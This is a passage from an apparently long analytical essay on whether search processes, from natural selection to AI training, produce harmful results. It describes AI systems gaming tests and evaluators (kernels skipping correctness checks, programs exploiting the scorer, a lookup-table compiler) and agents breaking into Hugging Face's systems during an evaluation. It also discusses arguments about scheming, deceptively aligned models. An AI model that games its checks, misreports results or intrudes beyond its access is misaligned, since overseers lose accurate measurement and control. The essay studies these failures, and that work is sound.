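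Wilson and his student William Swenson went further and applied selection to soil. They added a little well-mixed living soil to pots of sterilised soil and grew plants in them. They started each new round with soil from under the largest plants in one line and the smallest plants in the other. Over many rounds, the two lines of soil came to produce plants of different sizes. Wilson complains that results like these had almost no effect on biologists' opinion of group selection. He rejects the objection that the experiments are artificial, arguing that their groups form much as groups might in nature.

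At least one experiment has failed since Goodnight's review. In *Three Perspectives on Multilevel Selection*, Dimond (2014) selected groups of five female parasitic wasps for larger numbers of offspring. The number of offspring didn't rise, but the ratio of males to females changed, as Dimond had expected it might. He adds that by some definitions of a group, the experiment did not involve group selection.

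Defenders of group selection have a strong case that it can work and that simple models underestimate it. Their case that it is common in nature is weaker, because natural populations are not selected as whole groups every 37 days, as the beetles were in the experiments. Lecture slides from the University of Utah state that most biologists doubt its importance in nature, though the slides also acknowledge that the beetles responded more than models predict. Even if group selection does matter, that doesn't support the idea that foxes evolved to restrain their breeding. Goodnight, who defends group selection, counts Wynne-Edwards's explanation of population size among the field's dismal failures.

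### How far the analogy goes

Natural selection is strong evidence that a search without foresight can produce complicated and harmful designs. It is weaker evidence about brute-force search, because evolution never tries most of the space. A gene of 1,000 letters has only 3,000 neighbours that differ by a single letter, and a change usually has to be useful, or at least not too harmful, before it can spread and become the starting point for the next one. Large populations try many changes at once, and a slightly harmful one sometimes spreads by chance. Even so, evolution may never reach a very high-scoring design, whether good or terrible, if it would have to pass through many bad ones first.

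Natural selection also differs from most engineering searches because a genome succeeds by leaving more offspring than its rivals, so it can gain by harming them, whereas a shopping list can't improve its score by spoiling another list. This advantage explains the distorted sperm of mice, the cheating bacteria and Muir's aggressive hens. These cases are therefore a good guide to searches where candidates compete, but a poor one to searches that score each candidate separately. Wade's small populations are more relevant to the general argument, because he scored each one by its own number of adults, and part of the response was a behaviour that this number didn't measure.

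Natural selection in the wild also has no designer, so a parasite that destroys its host has not departed from anyone's intentions. Wynne-Edwards wrongly predicted what selection would produce, but he was not using it to get a result he wanted. Wild organisms can show that people are bad at predicting the results of a search, but an example of a search defeating someone's purpose has to include a person with a purpose, as Muir's does.

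Perhaps the most serious objection to a gloomy reading is that evolution produces a great deal of cooperation. Rankin and colleagues describe several ways in which this happens without any foresight:

- Relatives share genes, so a gene for restraint can spread when the animals that benefit from it are kin. Sinervo describes an experiment by David Pfennig in which cannibalistic salamander larvae were less likely to eat one another when they were siblings.
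- Policing removes the reward for selfishness, as when worker bees eat other workers' eggs.
- Taking more of a resource often brings diminishing returns. An animal can't make full use of an extremely large territory, so it gains little by fighting for one.
- Some apparent sacrifices pay for themselves. A meerkat that keeps watch for predators may be safer for doing so.

In each case the score happens to favour something that a benevolent planner would also like.

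The number of cooperative species alive today may still make the results of natural selection look better than they have been. Rankin and colleagues point out that populations without defences against common cheats have tended to die out, leaving those with good defences. Extinction has removed many of the search's worst results, but whole populations lived with those results first.

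## Evolutionary algorithms and automated program search

Engineers who run an evolutionary algorithm have a purpose, unlike natural selection, and they can often examine the winning design afterwards to learn why it scored best. They have used these algorithms since the 1990s to search for robot bodies, electronic circuits and software, and in recent years they have begun using language models to write the candidate programs.

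### Thirty-two anecdotes

For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic asked researchers for cases where an evolutionary algorithm had surprised them. They picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions and sorted them into four categories:

- Misspecified fitness functions, where the score rewarded something other than what the researcher wanted.
- Unintended debugging, where the winner took advantage of a fault in the software or hardware.
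- Exceeded expectations, where the search found a legitimate solution that the researcher had not considered or had thought impossible.
- Convergence with biology, where the result resembled something in nature. Some simulated soft robots, for example, came to crawl like inchworms, using opposing pairs of muscles.

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures, built from blocks, that could jump. His fitness function measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the winner was a motionless tower whose centre of gravity started high. Krcah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some of the new winners scored almost ten times better without jumping. Each was a long thin pole with a few large blocks on top. It kicked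 the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air. Krcah's change had closed one loophole but left another open, as one would expect from Arbital's argument about nearest unblocked strategies.

GenProg uses an evolutionary algorithm to repair faulty software. Its fitness function counts the tests that a patched program passes. When MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

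In another GenProg experiment, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers kept in text files. After several generations, many programs got perfect scores at once, though they plainly didn't work. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran. The scoring code gave a perfect score when there was nothing to compare with, so other programs got perfect scores too.

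In 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable that the aircraft hooks. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. They exploited a fault in the simulator by creating a force too large for it to store. The simulator recorded the force as zero, so the solutions scored well. On a real ship, the same software could have wrecked the aircraft.

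Antoine Cully and colleagues wanted a six-legged robot that could keep walking with a broken leg. They first searched in simulation for the fastest gait for every combination of the share of time each foot spent on the ground. The search even found a gait in which no foot ever touched the ground, which they had assumed was impossible. The robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows, and this counted because the researchers had measured only foot contact. The result did no harm, since they wanted as many different gaits as possible.

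We can't estimate from these stories how often searches go wrong, because researchers chose which surprises to submit, the organisers published about a third of them, and nobody counted the runs that went as expected. Practitioners' general experience is slightly better evidence. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, writes that nearly everyone in the field has encountered *reward hacking*, where a candidate gets a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. That is one expert's impression, but it makes the 32 cases hard to dismiss as freak events.

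Most of the cases were harmless because the search ran in a closed world. Lehman points out that researchers can debug a fitness function in simulation repeatedly, losing only time and computation when it fails. Simulated worlds also tend to contain little besides the task, so there is often nothing for a robot to break. A search that acts on the real world would not have these protections.

Researchers also noticed most of the faults quickly, because the score was implausibly good or because they watched a video of the winner. One fault took Charles Ofria more effort to find. He wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so his system measured each mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria had used the same inputs in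 every test, and the surviving organisms were those that stopped copying when they received those inputs.

Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal environment. Organisms then evolved that did the speed-enhancing tasks only some of the time, at random, so a mutant that did them half the time had an even chance of passing. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. This case bears on the fifth premise because a check that removes candidates during a search also selects for candidates that pass it, whether or not they have the fault.

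Some of the surprises were improvements. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light, and wondered whether they would get the textbook design, which steers by small corrections. Many of the robots spun their way to the light instead. Spinning worked at high speeds where the textbook design failed, and the robots got stuck in corners less often, even though it looks inefficient. The researchers worked out that spinning designs took up a very large part of the search space and the textbook design a tiny part, so the search was much more likely to find spinning first.

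### Circuits that used their surroundings

In a simulation, a search can exploit only what programmers have put there, including their mistakes. Adrian Thompson at the University of Sussex removed this limit in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) by testing every candidate on a real chip. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can reconfigure. He evolved the settings for a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits and allowed about 10⁵⁴² configurations. With a population of 50 over 5,000 generations, the algorithm ran about 250,000 tests in two to three weeks.

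The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. An engineer would normally time the input with a clock or components such as capacitors, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task impossible.

Each candidate circuit received five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. Its score was based on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Thompson's earlier experiments with a cruder score, which registered only whether the output was above or below a threshold, failed because evolution needs a path of very small improvements. With the finer score, the best circuit looked flawless by about generation 4,100, giving a steady five volts for one tone and zero for the other.

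Thompson then held the outputs of individual cells constant to see which ones the circuit needed. The circuit used only 32 cells, and some of those had no connected path to its output. One cell's output was not connected to anything, yet holding it constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

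Chip designers deliberately ignore these effects. They treat each cell as a logic gate that outputs 0 or 1, and disregard the voltages in between, because nobody could design a chip on paper while tracking every physical interaction. The evolutionary algorithm only changed bits and measured the results, so it could favour a circuit that relied on those interactions without anyone having to understand them.

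The circuit also depended on conditions that Thompson had not scored. He found that it worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but began to make errors when he heated it to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* overstates this fragility by saying that the circuit worked only at the specific temperatures in the laboratory. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the chip, the best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population was almost perfect there.

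Thompson wanted evolution to use the chip's physics, and the circuit did its job, so the scoring worked as he intended. The experiment shows that a designer could list the whole solution space, every setting of the 1,800 bits, and still not know what a given setting would do on a real chip.

The score did fail in an experiment by Paul Layzell. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe his attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so a score based on oscillation alone would have given evolution nothing to start from. Layzell therefore rewarded any output signal, even noise. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

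a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, and k is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency rewards a steady signal, and the last part is largest when f equals the target.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak signal with a rapidly changing frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board serving as the aerial. The radio signal was steady enough during the two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score.

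Layzell expected the circuits to generate a signal, but the score didn't require it. One circuit instead acted as a radio, picking up waves in the room that were not among the components he had supplied. Some of his successful oscillators also depended on the room, and stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced the radio, because its programmers would have had to think of including radio waves. Moving a search from simulation to reality therefore removes the simulator's faults but adds possibilities that nobody has listed.

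### Programs written by language models

Most random changes to a program break it. A language model can instead propose changes that a programmer might try, which makes the search much more productive. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses this method to evolve populations of programs. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes several systems that apply the method to themselves, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own code.

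In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. The company claimed that its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, a popular machine learning toolkit. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reports that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

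*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), an article updated on 24 February, reports that Sakana AI confirmed this and said that such a search could find ways to trick its own checks. A follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), gives examples with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Outsiders caught the error only after the company had published its results.

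Other groups have found similar tricks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes kernels that calculated the answer once, during the correctness check, and returned the stored copy during the timed run. Other kernels returned an object that did the calculation only when the checker compared it with the right answer, so the timed part included no arithmetic. The researchers responded by running several checks with random inputs and clearing the chip's cache before each timing.

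Kernels that game the measurement are hard to remove from a finished collection such as Sakana's archive, which contains about 30,000 kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared new kernels with the best ones in the archive on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers had to review the fastest kernel that had passed the tests, reject it if it was gaming the measurement or merely calling PyTorch, and move down the ranking until they found one they could accept.

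Evolution can also spread an exploit from a single candidate, because high scorers become parents and a candidate with an inflated score can fill the population with its descendants. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) studied five programming tasks and found that three of the scorers accepted programs that skipped most of the task. In the worst run on a transaction-scheduling task, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit.

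On another of these tasks, Cloudcast, programs plan how to send data across cloud networks. The simulator priced each plan using network data that the program itself supplied, so a program could lower its calculated cost by supplying false data. Rerunning the program gave the same false price, and the researchers could detect the problem only by comparing the program's network data with the real network. Removing an exploit of this sort made little difference to reported performance, lowering one search method's best result from 1.08 to 1.05.

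*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reports a different exploit on the same task. Some of the programs written by the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash searched the running functions for one that might be the evaluator, then used it to try out many plans and return the best. Random mutation would almost never produce such code, but the model had presumably learned how programmers usually name and arrange evaluators. The researchers noticed that legitimate programs scored no higher than about 0.01, so they discarded everything above 0.015. This removed the exploits they had seen, but it would also remove a genuine breakthrough and miss an exploit that produced an ordinary score.

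Sometimes the flaw is a missing check. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in its limited working memory. The evaluator didn't check that a program had kept the permitted number of items, and the search found a program that exploited this. The researchers added the check and corrected the program. Much later in another run, the search exploited the same kind of gap, and the researchers went back to a program from almost 200 steps earlier.

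*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) proposes having a second AI agent read each candidate's code and bar candidates with suspected exploits from becoming parents. This should slow the spread of exploits, but judging by Ofria's organisms, the search will favour any kinds of exploit the second agent misses.

In perhaps the clearest recent case, a search found a genuine solution and then passed it over. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with visible tests of individual features and hidden tests that combined the same features. One task was to write a C compiler. An agent wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the correct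 outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" only looked up answers in this table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search chose this version because it ranked candidates by the visible tests.

### How often searches exploit their evaluators

Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Far more often, an agent wrote features that worked separately but failed together. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping results could not find columns that the code for joining tables had added. The researchers count both kinds of failure as reward hacking because the visible score overstates how well the program works. But the database program is closer to ordinary unfinished work that the visible tests missed than to an evasion of the task like the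 lookup table.

The highest published rates are based on a similarly broad definition. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by the same four researchers, ran searches of 100 steps with three leading language models. On Kernel-Bench, a set of 43 kernel-writing tasks, 73.8% of the searches made a kernel faster when it ran alone but failed to speed up the training of a whole AI model. On ALE-Bench, a set of ten optimisation problems from programming contests, 46.8% of the searches improved the score on a few public cases but not on the full hidden set.

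The kernel figure probably includes some real speedups. If a kernel takes up 1% of the training time, doubling its speed shortens the whole run by only 0.5%, which small variations in timing could easily hide. The change over time is more informative. At step 10, the share of kernel searches that had improved the public score was 26 percentage points higher than the share that had improved the real one. By step 100, the gap had grown to 58 points. This suggests that the early steps found most of the real improvements, while later ones mainly improved the public score.

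The researchers also asked the model to look for signs of reward hacking in its own search. Doing this after every improvement in the public score lowered the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on the kernel tasks but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on the contest problems.

A larger search doesn't always lead to more reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues built a system that rewrote the code of an AI research agent 99 times over eight days. It kept a rewrite only if the new agent did better, which left seven. They then tested the agents on kernel tasks not used for selection. The reward-hacking rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, although nobody had selected for honesty. There were only 38 test cases, so this is a drop from about 21 cases to 12, and the true size of the effect is uncertain.

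The design of the score may explain part of the fall. While an agent worked, it saw only a public score, but the system chose between agents by their results on hidden data, so an agent that merely exploited the public score would tend to lose. The final agent's instructions also included a reminder that hidden data would decide the result. Srikanth and colleagues also mention that the system repaired a faulty scoring script, which gave up on all its test cases whenever one failed, instead of exploiting it. The repair would also tend to raise the agent's own score, because one failure no longer spoiled the rest, so a search that simply favoured higher scores would have kept it too.

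| Study | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, kernels | Faster kernel, no faster training | 73.8% |
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, contest problems | Better public score, no better hidden score | 46.8% |
| Srikanth and colleagues, starting agent | Kernel gain that failed in real use | 55% |
| Srikanth and colleagues, final agent | Kernel gain that failed in real use | 32% |
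| *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, worst scheduling run | Candidates scoring at the exploit's level | Over a third |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, warns that a single combined rate for reward hacking would be misleading because the term covers several different mechanisms, so these figures should not be averaged. It cites a test of a narrower kind of exploitation, in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited the evaluation 0.6% of the time and a version with additional reinforcement learning did so 13.9% of the time. Even the higher rate is far below those for kernels, which shows how much the rate depends on the task and the definition of reward hacking.

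These studies are still better evidence than the anecdotes, because they count the runs in which nothing went wrong. They suggest that high-scoring failures are not rare, at least among programs selected by automated tests. They are much weaker evidence about serious harm. A slow kernel or a broken database wastes money and may mislead its users, but none of these studies measured how often a search returns something dangerous.

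### Search or an agent with a goal

Exploitation can also make it hard to tell how capable an AI system is. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the horizon at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. It didn't consider these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, so anyone using the horizon to choose between models would be relying heavily on how METR counted cheating.

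A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that hundreds of agents had taken part and that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

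The Hugging Face incident resembles the earlier cases because a score was involved and the designers had not wanted the result. But in Feldt's case, a candidate program happened to produce a huge force, and the search kept it because of its score. The landing software was not looking for a fault in the simulator. According to METR, the Hugging Face agents were trying to find out about the scorer before they had anything to gain from it. Their break-in was not selected from thousands of randomly generated attempts. On that account, the incident is mainly a case of agents pursuing a goal.

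Search may still have contributed, because hundreds of agents can try more approaches than one agent can and are more likely to find one that works. Developers had also trained the agents by rewarding successful behaviour, a process that may or may not resemble blind search. The Cloudcast programs that looked for their evaluator are an intermediate case. A language model proposed the trick, probably using information about evaluators, and an evolutionary search then kept it because it scored well.

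The estimate np for the risk of a random search is a poor guide to the risk from an agent that understands what a scorer is. Such an agent can look for the scorer's weaknesses, and might find one in a handful of attempts even when p is tiny.

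## Whether AI training behaves like a blind search

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were neural networks, and training a neural network is itself a search. When people ask why anyone would program an AI to be dangerous, Holly Elmore replies in *AI is found, not designed* that nobody programs it. Engineers build a process that searches for a good combination of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does. Most combinations would be useless.

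The space of possible combinations is far too big to search by brute force, so developers use gradient descent. Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and supports a pause in AI development, doesn't claim that training is brute force and compares gradient descent to natural selection. Her description is accurate, but it doesn't settle which of the many well-performing combinations training will find.

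Training an AI model and using it can involve two different searches, which are easy to confuse. Training searches over *settings*, each a complete choice of values for all the parameters, and returns a model. When someone gives that model a task, it may search over plans. Training could reliably find good models that search for plans recklessly, or it could find a badly flawed model that never compares plans. Most of the published argument is about the search over settings.

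### The counting argument

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument. If a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then a draw from the space will probably be an X.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, applied this reasoning to the aims of AI systems in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). He worried about a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue another aim later. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on the possibility, calls such a model a schemer. A schemer and a model with the intended aim could act identically throughout training, so researchers couldn't tell them apart by their training scores.

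Hubinger compares models to people who follow the Bible for different reasons. Jesus follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he aims to do whatever the Bible says, and Blaise Pascal because he expects punishment if he disobeys. There is only one way to be Jesus and a modest number of ways to be Luther, but a huge number of ways to be Pascal, who can want anything in the long run. Hubinger argues that if all three types do equally well in training, training will probably produce a model like Pascal.

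Hubinger called this count a first pass and said that researchers understand very little about which models training tends to produce. Carlsmith favours an even more cautious version. There seem to be many ways for a model to scheme and still score well, so he gives scheming substantial weight unless someone can explain why training wouldn't produce it. He admitted that this was "not especially principled".

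### A count that gives the wrong answer

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) uses the same reasoning to reach a conclusion known to be false. Its example is a network that learns to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions from problems to answers has about 430 million digits. The network trained on 992 problems. Excluding functions that get any of these wrong shortens that number by only about 4,267 digits.

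Nearly all the remaining functions give arbitrary answers to the other problems, so if training picked evenly among them, the network would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. Such networks actually learn to answer problems they have not seen. Wider networks also usually do better, although the count implies that larger networks should do worse because they can represent more bad functions.

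Belrose and Pope use an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues to show that networks can represent the bad functions. Goldstein's team rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary gradient descent found a network that scored 98.5% on new examples, even though poisoned settings lay close to its path.

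Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that people should give every possibility the same probability when they have no reason to favour one. The probabilities this rule gives depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. Counting a die's six faces gives each a one-in-six chance, but treating every combination of its three angles of rotation as equally likely would imply that dice often come to rest on a corner.

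SE Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* similarly likens these arguments to the creationist claim that evolution could not have found working proteins because so few of the possible sequences work. The mistake is to treat natural selection as a random draw. Selection finds working proteins because whether a protein works affects the score. But a schemer and a model with the intended aim have the same training score, so the score doesn't favor either, and any preference has to come from elsewhere.

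The addition example therefore refutes any argument that infers a probability directly from the number of functions. It is much weaker evidence that schemers are unlikely, because it shows only that training favors a general rule over a list of arbitrary answers, and a schemer also follows a general rule. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The failure of one argument for scheming can't justify that much confidence, so their estimate has to rest mostly on the other reasons they briefly offer.

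### Counting settings instead of functions

Several commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings rather than functions. They argued that training picks a parameter setting, and many settings can produce the same function. Simple functions correspond to more settings because they leave more of the network's parameters free to vary.

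Suppose a network's parameters hold 1,000 bits and a general rule for addition needs 100 of them. The other 900 can take any values without changing the answers, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings implement this one rule. Memorising the training answers needs 600 bits, and the remaining 400 determine what the network does with new problems. This leaves 2⁴⁰⁰ memorising settings, each of which can implement a different function. Memorising functions can therefore outnumber the general rule by 2⁴⁰⁰ to 1, even though 2⁵⁰⁰ times as many settings implement the general rule as memorise the answers.

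Real parameters vary continuously, so researchers refer to the *volume* of a set of settings, the probability that a random draw will land in it. *Why AI works* gives the corresponding result for computer programs, that random ones are exponentially more likely to produce simple outputs than complicated ones. There is also some early practical evidence. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) describes how Schmidhuber used a probabilistic search over short programs to find a network's parameters from a few training examples. On several toy problems, the resulting network generalised better than any that standard training methods could find.

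So a count of settings correctly predicts that networks generalise. But does it also predict schemers?

Hubinger thinks AI training probably does behave like a blind search. He divides a capable model into knowledge of the world, a way of planning and an aim. Every capable model needs the first two, so he compares only the aims. Specifying exactly what people want takes many bits, whereas any simple long-term aim is enough for a schemer.

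The result depends heavily on his assumption that the other parts are the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the intended aim takes 60 bits to specify. If one aim in a million would turn a model into a schemer, specifying such an aim takes only about 20 bits. Schemers then have 40 more free bits, so their settings outnumber the intended ones by about a trillion to one. Now suppose scheming also needs 50 bits of extra machinery to hide the model's aim and recognise when training is over. The schemer then takes 70 bits in all, and the intended settings outnumber the scheming ones by about a thousand to one.

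Hubinger says scheming needs no extra machinery, because a capable model already knows about its training and can already plan. He accepts that a schemer must do more reasoning each time it acts, and that a preference for fast models would therefore make schemers less likely. Belrose and Pope think that scheming requires long chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to implement in the networks people build. They also argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically on subtle evidence that nobody can stop it. One commenter replied that anyone asking about a very powerful AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive. That is a fair point about ability, but an AI could be able to plan and deceive without doing so to protect a hidden aim.

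Nobody has measured these quantities. Hubinger says that people might need to supply 10 or 10,000 bits of extra selection to get the intended model, and that he doesn't know which.

Training can also produce an unintended rule in simpler cases. Hubinger describes a classifier trained on red shapes of one kind and blue shapes of another. When someone swaps the colours, it always classifies by colour rather than shape. In another experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when it was somewhere else. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training games fixed the problem.

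An enormous number of strange rules would have fitted those few extra games, but training produced none of them. It produced a simple unintended rule when one fitted the data, and the intended rule when the simple alternative no longer fitted. This is encouraging for problems where people can think of the alternative and test for it. It is less encouraging about schemers, because they would behave well in any test they recognised.

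### Networks found by guessing

If settings that generalise well take up most of the volume among settings that fit the training data, even a blind search should find them. Researchers call this the *volume hypothesis* and have tested it with *guess and check*. In this method, a computer draws complete settings at random until one fits the training data, without using gradients or earlier guesses.

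In 2023, Chiang and colleagues tried guessing the weights of small image classifiers. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the guessed networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent, and that wider networks did better.

These experiments have to use very few training examples. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) note that a random function answers n yes-or-no questions correctly with probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability is about one in a thousand for ten examples, one in a billion for 30 and one in 10³⁰ for 100. Networks can do better than this when the data has a simple pattern, but fitting a large dataset by guessing is still hopeless.

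Peleg and Hein also found problems with the earlier experiment's design and got a different result. In their tests, gradient descent generalised better than guessing, and widening the network helped gradient descent but not guessing. Deeper networks generalised worse with both methods, but Peleg and Hein were cautious about this finding because it contradicts a lot of other evidence.

Alexander and colleagues tried to settle the matter mathematically in a simpler model called matrix factorization. The task is to fill in a large table of numbers from a limited set of measurements, when the full table has a simple structure such as every row being a multiple of the same row. The network represents the table as a product of several matrices. They proved two results that point in opposite directions:

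- As the network gets wider, guess and check gets worse, until it does no better than drawing one setting and ignoring the data.
- As the network gets deeper, guess and check gets better, until it recovers the table perfectly. This result is for networks without the non-linear steps that real ones have.

This is roughly because a product of very wide random matrices looks like a table of unrelated numbers, so knowing some entries tells you nothing about the rest. But a product of many random matrices tends to have the simple structure already. Gradient descent did well in both cases in the experiments. So in at least some networks gradient descent has a helpful bias of its own, and in others the architecture provides it. Modern language models are both wide and deep, and the theorems don't establish which effect is stronger in them.

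Researchers can compare gradient descent with random sampling on larger datasets by estimating the sampling probabilities instead of guessing network settings at random. Chris Mingard and colleagues trained small networks many times on the same data and recorded how often training produced each function. They compared these frequencies with estimates of how often each function would appear among random settings that fit the data. Hubinger reports that the two were similar though not identical, which suggests that gradient descent finds roughly what a blind search would find given enough time.

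Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measured volume more directly by estimating how much of the parameter space around a trained network produces nearly the same behaviour. Networks that had overfitted their training data sat in smaller regions than those that generalised, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The volume also shrank as a language model trained, which is consistent with it learning something more complicated. However, their method covers only the region around one parameter setting, and many settings elsewhere in the space may produce the same function.

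Belrose argues against counting functions in her essay with Pope, and her later paper supports the view that volume explains much of what training finds. These positions are consistent because she doesn't claim in either work that schemers have a large volume.

### How far the small cases carry

Unlike the searches in the shopping and siren-world examples, guess and check stops at the first setting that fits. Its chance of returning a harmful setting is therefore the harmful share of the volume of settings that fit, however many guesses it needs. If training resembles this kind of blind search, the risk depends on that share, which better training data can reduce, as it did when the researchers moved the coin.

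AI training easily meets the fourth premise's requirement for a strong search. On Yudkowsky's measure, a function that gets all 992 addition problems right is one in 2¹⁴¹⁷³, or 14,173 bits, compared with 25 bits for the packet of salt. Nobody could find such a function by drawing at random. It is much less clear that the strength of the search favours harmful settings over harmless ones with the same score.

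Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) argues that the minds people could realistically build fill only a minuscule part of the space of possible minds, partly because developers train most powerful models on human text. He also cites a study in which researchers trained an image classifier by adjusting 40 parameters in a network with nearly 30 million. These points are a good reason not to expect a typical trained model to resemble a random mind, but they don't make the remaining possibilities easy to survey, since even 40 parameters with ten possible values each allow 10⁴⁰ settings.

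In large networks, gradient descent and guessing work very differently, even if they favour similar results. *How to guess a gradient* (2023) explains that the similarity between a random direction and the best one falls in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of parameters. With a billion parameters, the similarity is about 0.00003 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, so a random step is almost useless. Training without gradients can still work on smaller networks if it builds on earlier progress. *RSO* (2020) trained image classifiers with six to ten layers by trying random changes to the parameters near their starting values, and the results were competitive with gradient descent.

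The more important gap is that none of these image classifiers or tables has a long-term aim, so none of them could scheme. The experiments can show whether training picks solutions roughly in proportion to their volume, but not how much volume schemers take up.

Language models are also trained in stages, each starting where the last one stopped. Hubinger discusses a study in which researchers repeatedly trained the language model BERT on the same new data and got models that sometimes generalised very differently. He contrasts this with networks that eventually settle on one exact solution to an arithmetic task. If the path training takes affects the result, as it did for BERT, a draw from random starting settings poorly describes later training, because the model's earlier learning determines which settings it can easily reach.

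### Misbehaviour that spread beyond the training task

Two experiments from 2025 show this influence of earlier learning, and both produced behaviour that nobody had rewarded.

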